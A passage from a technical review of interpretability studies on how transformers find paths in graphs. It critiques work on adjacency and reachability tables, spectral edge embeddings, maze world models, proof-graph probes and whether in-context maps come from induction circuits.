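For their analysis of training, they simplify the model so that attention always reads the goal. With current node i and goal j, the logit for node k is then

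$$W^M_{ik} + W^V_{jk},$$

where $W^M$ belongs to the feed-forward block and $W^V$ to the attention head. Let $N_{ijk}$ be the number of times k comes next in the training data when the current node is i and the goal is j, and let $N_{ij}$ be the sum over k. With $p_{ijk}$ as the model's probability for k, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W^M_{ik}} = \sum_j N_{ij}\,p_{ijk} - \sum_j N_{ijk}.$$

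This gradient is the predicted number of times k follows i minus the actual number. If k never follows i, the gradient is always positive and training keeps lowering the weight. If k sometimes follows i, the gradient turns negative once the weight is low enough, which stops the decline. $W^M$ thus comes to resemble the adjacency table. The same argument applies to $W^V$, but only for reachability that the training paths show directly.

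Suppose the two-branch graph is the fixed graph. Training includes the path A1-A2-A3-A4 and the single edges S-A1 and S-B1, but no path from S to A4. When A4 is the goal, A2, A3 and A4 appear as next nodes in training, so $W^V$ gives them higher weights. A1 appears only as the start of a path to that goal, so training lowers its weight, as it does for B1. At S, the adjacency table supports both A1 and B1, and the reachability table supports neither. To choose A1, the model would have to combine the edge S-A1 with the path from A1 to A4.

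Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers and extracted the corresponding tables from their weights. To get the adjacency table, they passed each node's embedding through the feed-forward block, added the embedding itself and converted the sum into logits. In the one-layer model of a 100-node graph, all large entries in this table matched real edges. In the reachability table, only the pairs shown in training stood out. Reachable pairs that weren't shown had almost the same weights as unreachable pairs.

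Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was usually much lower on test pairs where the model would have to go two or more steps from the start before meeting a node that training had shown to lead to the goal, even with six layers and six heads. They attribute the failure to next-token prediction, because in the simplified model a higher weight for A1 would also raise its probability at nodes where A1 never came next.

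They describe this as a fundamental limitation of current transformers, which seems too strong. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' models found the first step to goals whose paths weren't in the training data, which requires this kind of reachability. A vector that encodes a node's place in the graph can provide it, but two added tables can't. The two studies used different graphs and training formats, so comparing them doesn't show why one kind of model succeeded.

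*ALPINE* also suggests why width affects where edges are stored. Its formula for adjacency has one term from the embedding and one from the feed-forward block. A narrow embedding can represent only a limited adjacency table, so later layers may have to supply the missing neighbours, as in Dai and colleagues' 96-wide model. In *ALPINE*'s experiments with the width fixed at 120, accuracy fell as the graph grew from 100 to 500 nodes, and adding layers helped only slightly.

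But the width doesn't have to match the number of nodes. Wang and colleagues also tested models on Blocksworld, a block-stacking planning problem, represented as a graph of 73 states. Models of width 30, 60 and 120 all came close to 100 percent accuracy, though the narrower ones took longer to train. None of the test pairs required the model to join separate training paths over two or more steps, so Blocksworld doesn't test the claimed limitation.

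### Patterns with more nodes

If models merge tokens step by step, larger patterns should need more layers. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sequence to Structure*, trained GPT-style models to list the nodes of a given pattern in directed graphs of 4 to 16 nodes. With 300,000 training graphs, a fourth layer helped with every pattern in this table except the triangle:

| Pattern | Nodes | Accuracy with 3 layers | Accuracy with 4 layers |
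|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Square | 4 | 72.5% | 94.0% |
| Diamond | 4 | 61.9% | 87.7% |
| Pentagon | 5 | 70.6% | 86.3% |
| House | 5 | 74.6% | 83.9% |

The researchers conclude that the number of layers needed for 85 percent accuracy follows the number of nodes, with five-node patterns needing five layers. The house pattern fits this rule, but the pentagon passes 85 percent with four layers.

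In the proposed mechanism, called induced subgraph filtration, the model first identifies part of a pattern and then adds nodes to it in later layers. The evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of the vector at the last graph token, with each point labeled by its graph's answer. In layer 2, graphs whose answer is the square 2-4-3-1 lie near graphs whose answers share two of its nodes. In layer 3, they move closer to graphs with the answer 0-4-3-1, which shares three, and in the last layer, graphs with different answers separate. This is consistent with the model assembling the pattern gradually, but the plots show only which vectors are similar, not which operation produced them.

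*From Sequence to Structure* proves that a transformer can identify progressively larger parts of a pattern, layer by layer. The proof's construction keeps an entry for every choice of k nodes from a graph of n nodes, so the width grows as $n^k$. A square in a 16-node graph would need 65,536 entries. The trained models are only 384 wide, so they must use a more compact method, which the theorem doesn't describe.

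Models can also take a shortcut when they read the question. In one experiment, a model had to find either triangles or squares, and the prompt could describe the requested pattern by its edges. Accuracy was 84.9 percent with the full description of a square and 84.7 percent when the single letter D replaced it. D appears only in the description of the square, so the model could tell the two requests apart from that letter alone.

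The researchers looked for the same gradual separation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a pretrained language model with eight billion parameters. After they fine-tuned it on 1,000 triangle problems, it solved 58.9 percent of the test problems. Similar answers were easier to tell apart at layer 23 than at layer 17. This extends the observation to a much larger model, though one that was fine-tuned for the task and was far less accurate on triangles than the small models.

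### Tracing pretrained language models

*GraphGhost* applies attribution graphs to five pretrained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts are questions in mathematics, logic and science, and none of them lists a graph. The researchers build the graph themselves. They start at the final answer, trace which tokens contributed to it, and then do the same for each of those tokens that the model generated. They combine the results for many questions into one graph per dataset, in which each node is a token paired with a layer.

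Merging also has a different meaning here. The researchers measure it by in-degree, the number of nodes that feed into a given node. Tokens with a high in-degree, such as the full stop, "the" and the space, may collect information from many places, but this differs from joining two edges that share a node. The study therefore doesn't show that pretrained models use the small models' path-finding mechanism.

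It does include interventions. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting the activations for "the" at layer 20 to zero made the model switch from English to Chinese in the middle of an answer. Doing the same to the full stop at layer 25 changed the steps of an arithmetic solution and corrected the answer from 19 to 17. Zeroing "the" at layer 27 made the model repeat itself endlessly. These nodes clearly affect the output, but setting an activation to zero can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the information that activation normally carries.

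The researchers silenced single nodes from the ten they ranked highest. This changed the answer in 58 percent of cases on average in Qwen3-0.6B, 46 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 28 percent in the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They conclude that larger models are more stable. However, the Llama model comes from a different family, its transcoders had a sparsity penalty one tenth as strong, and the thresholds for keeping nodes were different, so the difference in results may not be due to size.

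## Probing: how graph position and distance appear in the activations

Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose a geometric memory, in which a model chooses the next node by comparing distances between vectors instead of following edges. If we ignore the arrows in the two-branch graph, A4 is three steps from A1 and five from B1, so such a model would pick A1. The comparison takes no more work on a branch of length 100 than on one of length 4.

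The main computation is building the vectors. Training can do this once for a graph stored in the weights, but the model has to rebuild the vectors in every forward pass when the graph is given in the prompt.

### A spectral embedding of the two-branch graph

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) argue that small transformers build such vectors for the edges of a graph in the prompt rather than for its nodes. They use the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and connects two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. If we ignore edge directions, the two-branch graph is a chain of nine nodes from A4 to B4, and its line graph is a chain of eight nodes from A3-A4 to B3-B4.

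The positions come from the normalized Laplacian of the line graph, a matrix with the entries

$$\bar L_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = j,\\ -1/\sqrt{d_i d_j} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are joined},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of i in the line graph. An eigenvector x of this matrix satisfies $\bar L x = \lambda x$ and gives every edge a number. If x has length 1, then

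$$\lambda = \sum_{i \sim j} \left(\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right)^2,$$

where the sum runs over joined pairs. A small eigenvalue λ therefore means that edges that share a node get similar numbers, apart from the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. Its eigenvector depends only on the number of neighbours, so the embedding leaves it out and uses the next ones as coordinates.

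For the chain of eight, coordinate k of edge j is $\sqrt{d_j/7}\,\cos(\pi k j/7)$ for k from 1 to 6, counting from j = 0 for A3-A4 to j = 7 for B3-B4. The first two coordinates give these distances to A3-A4, the only edge at the goal:

| Edge | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Distance to A3-A4 with coordinate 1 | Distance with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3-A4 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0 | 0 |
| A2-A3 | 0.482 | 0.333 | 0.104 | 0.113 |
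| A1-A2 | 0.333 | −0.119 | 0.045 | 0.499 |
| S-A1 | 0.119 | −0.482 | 0.259 | 0.898 |
| S-B1 | −0.119 | −0.482 | 0.497 | 0.993 |
| B1-B2 | −0.333 | −0.119 | 0.711 | 0.868 |
| B2-B3 | −0.482 | 0.333 | 0.860 | 0.861 |
| B3-B4 | −0.378 | 0.378 | 0.756 | 0.756 |

Cohen and colleagues turn this into a path-finding algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation, which repeats three steps until it reaches the goal:

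1. Take the embeddings of all edges at the current node and all edges at the goal.
2. Compute the distance between each edge in one group and each edge in the other.
3. Pick the edge at the current node with the smallest distance, and move to its other end.

With both coordinates, the algorithm finds the whole path. At S it chooses S-A1 (distance 0.898) over S-B1 (0.993), and every later edge on the path is closer to the goal than the one before. With only the first coordinate, it still moves from S to A1 and then to A2. But at A2 the edge back to A1 has a distance of 0.045 and the edge to A3 has a distance of 0.104, so the algorithm goes back to A1. This happens because the factor $\sqrt{d}$ shrinks the value of the last edge on the branch.

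More coordinates don't always help. With three coordinates, S-B1 is closer to A3-A4 (0.994) than S-A1 is (1.145), so the algorithm takes the wrong branch. With all eight eigenvectors, every edge would be equally far from every other, because the rows of an orthogonal matrix are unit vectors at right angles to each other.

### What the two-layer models show

Cohen and colleagues trained GPT-style models with two layers and a width of 512 to write shortest paths in connected, undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. Such graphs have about 12 million distinct shapes, and the test set contained only shapes absent from training. The model reached 99.42 percent accuracy with about a million training examples. Models with one layer could not learn the task. A single attention head was enough, though more heads sped up learning and reduced errors. Most errors involved graphs with many paths only slightly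 longer than the shortest.

The prompt has a marker after each edge, and the researchers examined the vectors at these markers. In the second layer, they found one kind of head that attends to the edges at the current node and another that attends to the edges at the goal. The algorithm compares the same two groups of edges. In the four-head model, with weights measured relative to the largest in each example, the first kind of head gave relevant edges an average weight of 0.75 and other edges 0.029. For the second kind, the averages were 0.868 and 0.036.

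To test whether the vectors encode spectral positions, the researchers compared two sets of distances for 10,000 test graphs. They computed one set from the main principal components of the marker vectors after the first layer (the directions in which those vectors vary most) and the other from the eigenvectors of the line graph. The cosine similarity between the two sets peaked at 0.928, 0.907 and 0.909 for models with one, two and four heads, using four components and four eigenvectors in each case. For eight heads, it peaked at 0.826, using twenty components and seven eigenvectors.

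These values overstate how good the embedding is in any one forward pass. The researchers relabelled and reshuffled each graph 100 times and averaged the distances, partly to offset the effect of the causal mask, but the model has to answer from a single ordering. The comparison also lacks a baseline, and some of the similarity would arise without any spectral computation. If each marker held only the two labels of its edge, the vectors for S-A1 and A1-A2 would be somewhat similar because both would contain A1. A model that stored sets of reachable nodes would also give nearby edges similar vectors, because their sets overlap.

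Spectral Line Navigation found the shortest path in 99.32 percent of test cases, almost matching the model's own accuracy. The first coordinate alone was enough for roughly 80 percent of graphs. For the others, Cohen and colleagues added coordinates as needed, and they report how many each graph required. The 99.32 percent figure therefore seems to depend on knowing how many coordinates give the right answer, which a model can't check. The two-branch example needs exactly two coordinates.

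The trained model may avoid the failure with one coordinate in a simpler way. Its attention to the edge it has just used drops. An algorithm that excluded that edge would continue from A2 to A3, but the published algorithm has no such rule.

Cohen and colleagues report no evidence of conventional step-by-step search. During training, the model first learned to connect adjacent nodes, and then its accuracy on all longer paths rose together. A model that learned to extend its search one edge at a time would be expected to improve gradually, from short paths to long ones. However, nodes in a ten-node graph are at most nine steps apart, and Ye and colleagues found that two-layer models that compose edges can handle paths of up to nine steps. The graphs are therefore too small to distinguish the two methods by accuracy alone.

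Cohen and colleagues used the spectral account to predict that a model narrower than 45 dimensions could not represent the full Laplacian of a ten-node graph, because such a graph can have up to 45 edges. A model of width 32 failed and one of width 64 succeeded, and the narrower model learned once the graphs had at most 25 edges. These results agree with the prediction, but an embedding with four coordinates doesn't need 45 dimensions. The narrower model may have lacked the capacity to represent something else, such as the edge list.

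### Distance to the goal in a memorized graph

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, give a similar account for a single 200-node directed acyclic graph stored in the model's weights. For the analysis, they reduced the transformer to one attention layer with one head and no feed-forward block. This model attended mostly to two tokens, the goal g and the current node c.

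They then wrote down a simplified version of the model. It takes the value vectors that the head computes for these two tokens, adds them, and picks the node k whose token embedding $e_k$ has the largest product with the sum:

$$\text{next node} = \arg\max_k\; (v_g + v_c)^\top e_k.$$

This rule found a valid path for 99.8 percent of 500 start-goal pairs held out from training, and the full model found one for 99.6 percent. In a larger sample, the rule and the model produced the same path more than 75 percent of the time.

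The rule is meant to split the choice into two parts. The term $v_c^\top e_k$ should be large only if an edge leads from c to k, and $v_g^\top e_k$ should be larger the closer k is to g. If the two-branch graph were in the weights, the first term would be equally large for A1 and B1 at S, and the second would be larger for A1 when the goal is A4. Wang and colleagues derived the same sum in *ALPINE*, but with a table of reachable nodes in place of distance.

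The near-perfect match in accuracy mainly confirms that the goal and current node are the only tokens that matter, because the rule keeps most of what a one-layer attention model computes. The main evidence for distance is a separate measurement, in which $v_g^\top e_k$ fell by about 0.106 for each additional step of average path length from k to g. Khona and colleagues use the same slope to explain why the model tends to choose short paths even though it was trained on paths of all lengths.

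Their use of two different vectors per node also lets them represent the direction of edges, a problem Cohen and colleagues avoid by using undirected graphs. Ordinary distance between two points is the same both ways, but S leads to A4 and not the reverse. The product of a value vector and a token embedding can differ between the two directions.

The one-layer model that memorized a 200-node graph generalized to all held-out pairs once its width passed about 20. Giving every node a separate arbitrary direction would take 200 dimensions, so the node vectors must share directions, as expected if they encode positions in the graph.

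A model could learn distances fairly directly from Khona and colleagues' data, which contained every edge and all paths between a fifth of the connected pairs. Many nodes therefore appeared in training alongside goals several steps away. Noroozizadeh and colleagues make the stronger claim that vectors reflect distance even between nodes that never occurred together. The Laplacian offers a possible explanation, because its low eigenvectors give neighbours similar numbers and so produce a map of the entire graph, although each constraint concerns only one edge. But associative memory would fit the same edges, and the researchers state in their paper's title that it is unclear why training produces the map instead.

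### Mazes: a fixed grid with changing walls

A maze on a grid is a graph whose nodes are cells and whose edges are openings between adjacent cells. It combines both settings. The positions of the cells never change, so a model can store them in its weights, but the openings differ from one prompt to the next.

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, found information about grid distance and walls in different vectors. The initial vectors of the cell tokens reflected distance, but only over short ranges. They can't reflect the walls, which change from maze to maze. The researchers looked for the walls in the vector at the last token of the prompt, training one linear probe for each side of each cell.

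Their best model had 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters. It wrote the exact shortest path in 82.4 percent of loop-free 6-by-6 mazes. As on star graphs, the first choice was hardest (86.7 percent correct, against 99.2 percent for a random later cell before the end). The probes were most accurate at layer 2, where a single vector contained a nearly complete map of the maze, and less accurate in later layers. Across the models they trained, the successful sets of probes were over 90 percent accurate.

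In a loop-free 6-by-6 maze, always guessing "wall" on the outer border and "open" everywhere else would be right for about 65 percent of the sides. The probes clearly did better than this baseline. But a smaller model trained on corridors without forks had no clear linear map of the maze, and some other models in the study solved mazes well without one. Either models can solve mazes without such a map, or some store it in a form that linear probes miss.

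*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) traces where the map comes from in two six-layer models, which have about 19 million parameters each and solved 96.6 and 94.3 percent of mazes. In the prompt, each opening between two adjacent cells ends with a semicolon, and heads in the first layer copy both cells into the semicolon's position. Brinkmann and colleagues found the same first step, called token merging, in their work on trees.

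Spies and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but reconstructs the vector it receives instead of a block's output. In the model with rotary position encoding (which builds relative position into the attention scores), each opening had its own feature. In the model with learned position vectors, each opening had two features, one specific to it and one shared by all semicolons. Replacing a head's output with its average from mazes lacking a particular opening weakened that opening's feature, so the heads write the features.

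Each feature represents a single edge. The features show that the models' first layer assembles the edges from the prompt into a list, which any search method would need. The features don't encode distances between cells that are far apart.

### Proof graphs in Qwen3 models

*LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pretrained language models represent the graph behind a written proof. Its main dataset, ProofWriter, contains short sets of facts and rules such as "Green people are young". Each fact or conclusion used in the correct proof is a node, and an edge leads from each premise to what follows from it. The researchers gave the model the full set of facts and rules followed by one statement, and averaged the activations over that statement's tokens.

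The probes were trained to predict three properties. Depth is a statement's position in the proof, measured by the longest chain from it to the final conclusion. Distance is the longest chain between two statements if one leads to the other. Adjacency is whether a single edge joins them. If the path from S to A4 were a proof, A1 would have a depth of 1 and a distance of 3 to A4. Each probe is a single linear direction, so it can hardly compute the graph by itself.

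In Qwen3-14B, all three probes improved quickly through the early layers, peaked near layer 25 and then declined slightly. The probes placed statements from early in the proof best using activations from earlier layers, and statements near the conclusion best using later layers. They did much worse when the input was the statement without the facts and rules, worse still when they used word counts instead of activations, and almost at chance when trained on shuffled labels. The same pattern appeared on arithmetic problems, for which GPT-5 mini extracted the graphs from worked solutions.

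These baselines make it unlikely that the result comes from a very flexible probe or from clues in the statement's own words, but the probe could still rely on some simple comparisons between the statement and the facts. For instance, a premise appears word for word earlier in the prompt and a derived conclusion doesn't, so a probe could tell them apart by that difference. An untrained copy of the model would have been a useful additional control.

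The three measures also overlap heavily. In the test set, 90 percent of pairs whose depths differ by one are adjacent, compared with 11 percent or less for larger differences. Given the true depths, a rule that labeled every pair differing by one as adjacent would reach an F1 score of about 0.86. Good adjacency predictions therefore add little to good depth predictions.

For path finding, a bigger limitation is that the graph contains only statements from the correct proof. In the two-branch graph, this would mean probing S and A1 to A4 but not B1 to B4. The probes show that activations reflect the order of the correct steps, but not that they distinguish the correct branch from the wrong one.

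### Distance for existence, direction for type

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, tested for a more specific geometry, in which the distance between two entities' vectors shows whether they are related and the direction from one to the other shows the type of relation. The probe applies a linear map $B$ to the activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two entities and predicts their graph distance as $\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert$. It also learns a direction for each type of relation and compares $B(h_i - h_j)$ with these directions.

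The prompts describe small graphs from five domains: ordered variables, objects on a grid, social interactions, family trees and metro maps. The researchers shuffled the descriptions and read the activations from a list of all entities, added at the end in a fixed order, so that closeness in the text would not be mistaken for closeness in the graph.

In an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe worked best around layers 12 to 15. The rank correlation between predicted and true distances reached about 0.80, and the score for relation types reached about 0.50 to 0.70. Both scores stayed near zero on the same architecture with random weights. On new graphs, the probe still worked with new wording for the relations, but its scores dropped considerably with entity names it had not seen.

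Straight-line distances can't match path lengths in every graph. Suppose the two branches are metro lines that meet at S, and the model places them at right angles, with one unit per stop. A3 and B2 are then about 3.6 units apart, closer than S and A4 at 4 units, even though the first pair is five stops apart and the second only four. Metro maps had the lowest scores for relation type and peaked in later layers, which is consistent with this distortion. But the distortion doesn't necessarily prevent path finding. For a path from S to A4, A1 would be 3 units from A4 and B1 about 4.1, so comparing these distances would still give A1 as the next stop.

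Scores also fell as the graphs gained entities. For social interactions and metro maps, adding two entities cut the type score by more than half. A geometry that works for a few entities may therefore be of little use for a search through 41 nodes.

### Model size and probe scores

Both studies of pretrained models find that probes can read graph structure more easily from larger models. Diego-Simón and colleagues probed the middle layer of Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scores rose with size in all five domains. They kept the probe's output at 128 dimensions, and models with random weights stayed near chance at every size, so wider activations alone don't produce the trend.

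Zhong and colleagues measured how well the three probes together could reconstruct the proof graph while Qwen3 models wrote their answers. Reconstruction quality stayed low and nearly flat in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and improved slightly in the 1.7-billion model. In the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, it started higher and kept improving as they wrote. Within the 14-billion model, reconstructions for correct and incorrect answers started at similar quality, but only those for correct answers kept improving.

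This could mean that larger models use a graph-like representation that small ones lack. It could equally mean that all the models use the same kind of representation, but it is more accurate in larger ones because they process the text better. Probe scores can't distinguish these explanations, since better text processing alone would raise them.

### Which studies change the activations

Three of the six studies only read information out, and the other three also intervene on it:

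| Study | Graph | Information read out | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | In the prompt, up to 10 nodes | Distances between edges | None |
| Khona and colleagues | In the weights, 200 nodes | Distance to the goal | None |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Mazes in the prompt | Walls around each cell | None |
| Spies and colleagues | Mazes in the prompt | Single openings | Switch an opening's feature on or off |
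| Zhong and colleagues | Proofs from facts and rules in the prompt | Depth, distance and adjacency | Shift all three towards the correct proof |
| Diego-Simón and colleagues | Relations in the prompt | Distance and relation type | Add the direction for a relation type |

In the cleanest experiments, which used mazes, Spies and colleagues set a feature to its highest observed value or to zero at every semicolon, and the model changed its path as if the maze had changed. Adding an opening this way worked better than removing one, possibly because other positions still contained the removed opening. The models could also handle more added openings than they had seen in training, but failed when a longer prompt listed the same openings as text. Their difficulty with larger mazes therefore seems to come partly from reading the prompt.

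Earlier attempts to steer maze models along directions from linear probes failed. Spies and colleagues suspect that in models with learned position vectors, a probe's direction mixes the feature for a specific opening with the feature shared by all semicolons. An accurate probe can therefore still give a poor direction for steering.

Diego-Simón and colleagues added the direction for a relation type to the activation of the correct answer. This raised the answer's probability, and adding the opposite direction lowered it, with the largest effects in the middle layers. They didn't intervene on distance. The model's answers were also worse when the probe got relation types wrong, but not when it got distances wrong. The evidence that the model uses this geometry is therefore weakest for distance, which matters most to connectivity.

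Zhong and colleagues did include distance. They paused Qwen3-4B after 384 tokens of an answer and slightly shifted its activations at layer 21, so that the probes' predictions moved closer to the correct proof graph. On problems the model originally got wrong, correct answers rose from 47 to 63 out of 363 attempts, and to 73 with two further shifts later in the answer. Results on problems it originally got right barely changed.

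The first gain is small and might be due to chance, though that is less likely for the larger one. But the shift is computed from the correct proof, so it may give the model information about the answer. The shift is also compared only with no shift. A random shift of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from the disturbance itself. Because depth, distance and adjacency changed together, the result also can't show that distance matters on its own.

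None of the six studies changes distance alone, which would be the most direct test of whether a model chooses nodes by comparing distances. In Cohen and colleagues' model, one could move the vector for S-B1 closer to the vector for A3-A4 within the four main components, leaving everything else unchanged. If the model then chose B1, it would be relying on the distance. If it still chose A1, the spectral geometry would more likely be a by-product of some other search method.

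## Attention patterns and interventions in pretrained language models

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, came close to testing whether a pretrained model uses distances between vectors. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, random walks on a graph it had never seen. Its activations came to mirror the graph, and shifting an activation within this map changed the model's prediction. Later studies dispute whether the model needs the map, because copying from earlier in the walk could give the same predictions.

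### A random walk in the prompt

Park and colleagues place 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. A walk starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour. The prompt contains only the resulting sequence of words, and the model predicts the next one. Accuracy, measured as the total probability the model assigns to valid neighbours of the last word, reaches about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words.

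The researchers averaged the vectors at each word's most recent occurrences and plotted the first two principal components to see the map. At layer 26, the 16 averages gradually formed a grid. The researchers also found rings and hexagonal lattices, and similar maps in four other models with one to nine billion parameters. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual order of the days stayed in the first two components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

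The researchers measured the fit between vectors and graph with the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector of word i and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low energy means that neighbours have similar vectors. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to make valid predictions.

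### Two explanations on a short walk

A smaller grid shows the alternative. Suppose apple, bird and milk form the top row, with sand, sun and plane below them, and the walk so far is:

`apple bird sun sand apple bird milk plane sun bird`

The valid next words are apple, milk and sun. If the model uses a map, the vectors for these three words have moved close to the vector for bird, and the model picks a word with a nearby vector.

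Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the induction circuit is enough to predict a valid next word. Bird is followed by sun the first time it appears and by milk the second, so a previous-token head writes "bird" into the positions of sun and milk. At the final bird, an induction head attends to those positions and copies sun and milk. Both are valid because consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours.

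The explanations differ on whether apple can be predicted after bird when it has come before bird but never after it. Apple is as close to bird on a map as milk is, but the circuit gives no basis for predicting it. Long walks hide this difference. The 4-by-4 grid has 24 edges, so a walk of 1,400 words crosses each edge about 29 times in each direction, which lets the circuit retrieve every neighbour.

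Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. Their baseline assumes that the model answers correctly as soon as the current word has appeared once before. With n words and a context of length l, the chance of this is about

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l},$$

or 87 percent after 50 words on a 25-word grid. The model improved much more slowly, and requiring two earlier occurrences didn't fit its accuracy either. However, this rules out only perfect copying. A real induction circuit may need many repetitions before the copied words outweigh the model's other predictions.

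### Removing the heads

Arditi tested the circuit by setting the outputs of selected attention heads to zero. To choose the heads, he gave the model random token sequences that repeat once, as in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). He then ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they attend to the previous token, or to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence.

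| Heads set to zero | Approximate accuracy on the grid |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads outside the two top groups | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Just under 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

A random guess among the 16 words would score 0.19. Both kinds of head clearly matter, and the comparison with random heads makes it unlikely that general damage explains the drop in accuracy. Removing the 32 induction heads left the map intact but lowered accuracy to 0.40, so an intact map is not enough for good predictions. The map may still matter, since the induction heads might use it.

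Removing the previous-token heads disrupted the map as well. Arditi suggests that these heads create it as a side effect, by adding the previous word's vector to the current position. Averaged over a long walk, the vector for bird then contains bird plus a mixture of apple, milk and sun. In his simplified model, each word starts with a random vector $e_i$ and becomes

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j,$$

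where N(i) is the set of its neighbours. One such step was enough to produce a clear 4-by-4 grid in the plot.

For the small grid, we can calculate the effect by assuming that the random vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random vectors with 4,096 dimensions. After mixing, the dot product is between 0.67 and 1 for neighbours, 0.25 or 0.33 for words two steps apart, and 0 for apple and plane, which are three steps apart. Mixing direct neighbours therefore produces some information about distance without any search, but only up to two steps. On a larger graph, all pairs more than two steps apart would have a dot product of 0.

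Arditi acknowledges that real heads transform a vector before adding it, so they can't add two words' vectors directly. He also can't fully explain why the map appears late, since the previous-token heads are active from the start. The averages cover only recent occurrences, so the explanation can't simply be that a longer context makes them less noisy. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) may provide the missing part of the explanation, with a theory in which the vectors converge towards the graph's structure over context and layers.

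### Shifting and deleting the map

Park and colleagues changed the vector at the last word of the walk by replacing its first two or three principal components with those of another word. They then checked whether the model predicted a neighbour of that other word. With three components, it did so in 68 percent of cases on the grid and 77 percent on the ring, compared with 16 and 17 percent for a random vector. They describe this as a preliminary test that shows some causal role.

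This result fits both explanations because a word's average vector contains its identity as well as its place on the map. Moving "bird" to the place of "plane" may cause an induction head to match that position to earlier occurrences of "plane" and copy whatever followed them.

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) removed three dimensions that held the model's map of the grid in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while removing three random dimensions left it at 89.7 percent. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28 percent, and removing the map as well reduced it to 20 percent, close to the 18.8 percent expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part, but not all, of how these heads help the model.

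The deleted dimensions affect the prediction, so the map is probably not a pure by-product. But they may matter because they carry the previous word's identity, which the induction head needs for its lookup. Ransome's other measurements support this explanation. The map occupied similar dimensions from one walk to the next when the same words were in the same cells, but the dimensions had little in common when he moved the words to new cells, as one would expect if each word's vector contains its neighbours.

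### Walks from two graphs at once

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to settle the question with prompts made of 100-token segments, each a walk on either a 4-by-4 grid or a 16-word ring. In one version both graphs used the same 16 words, so a word could have different neighbours in each. When prompts were half grid and half ring, both shapes were visible in the activations, in orthogonal subspaces. The researchers argue that copying would have produced a single blend.

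The right angle doesn't support this argument, because principal components are always at right angles. Mixing could also explain the separate patterns, since it would add both the grid neighbours and the ring neighbours to a word's vector, and a principal component analysis might then separate them again. Running Arditi's simplified model on mixed walks would test this, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

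They also found that the model needed more context to adopt the grid than the ring, which they attribute to a bias against complex graphs. By their measure, listing the grid's 24 edges takes 96 bits, while listing the ring's 16 takes 64. Copying could also explain the difference, because the grid has 48 possible transitions from one word to the next and the ring has 32, so each transition occurs less often in a grid walk of the same length.

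For their causal tests, Kowalyshyn and colleagues paired a grid prompt with a ring prompt that ended in the same word. They measured a contrast Δ, the average logit of that word's grid neighbours minus the average logit of its ring neighbours. They then ran the ring prompt with the final position's activation from the grid prompt. The normalized effect is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{ring}}}{\Delta_{\text{grid}} - \Delta_{\text{ring}}},$$

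so 0 means no change and 1 means that the grid's predictions have fully replaced the ring's. Over 200 pairs with 1,400 tokens each, the effect was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30.

The near-perfect effect at layer 30 is unsurprising, because the model computes its prediction from this position only two layers later. The vector at layer 30 may already contain the answer, whichever mechanism produced it.

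Kowalyshyn and colleagues therefore looked separately at grid neighbours whose edge to the final word never appeared in the ring prompt. Patching raised the contrast for these held-out edges above zero at layer 26 and to 2.0 at layer 30. They take this as evidence against simple replay of observed transitions. However, the patched activation came from the grid prompt, where those edges almost certainly appeared. An induction circuit could have copied the neighbours there, and the patch would have carried them into the ring prompt. A better test would leave an edge out of the grid walk itself and check whether the model still predicts it.

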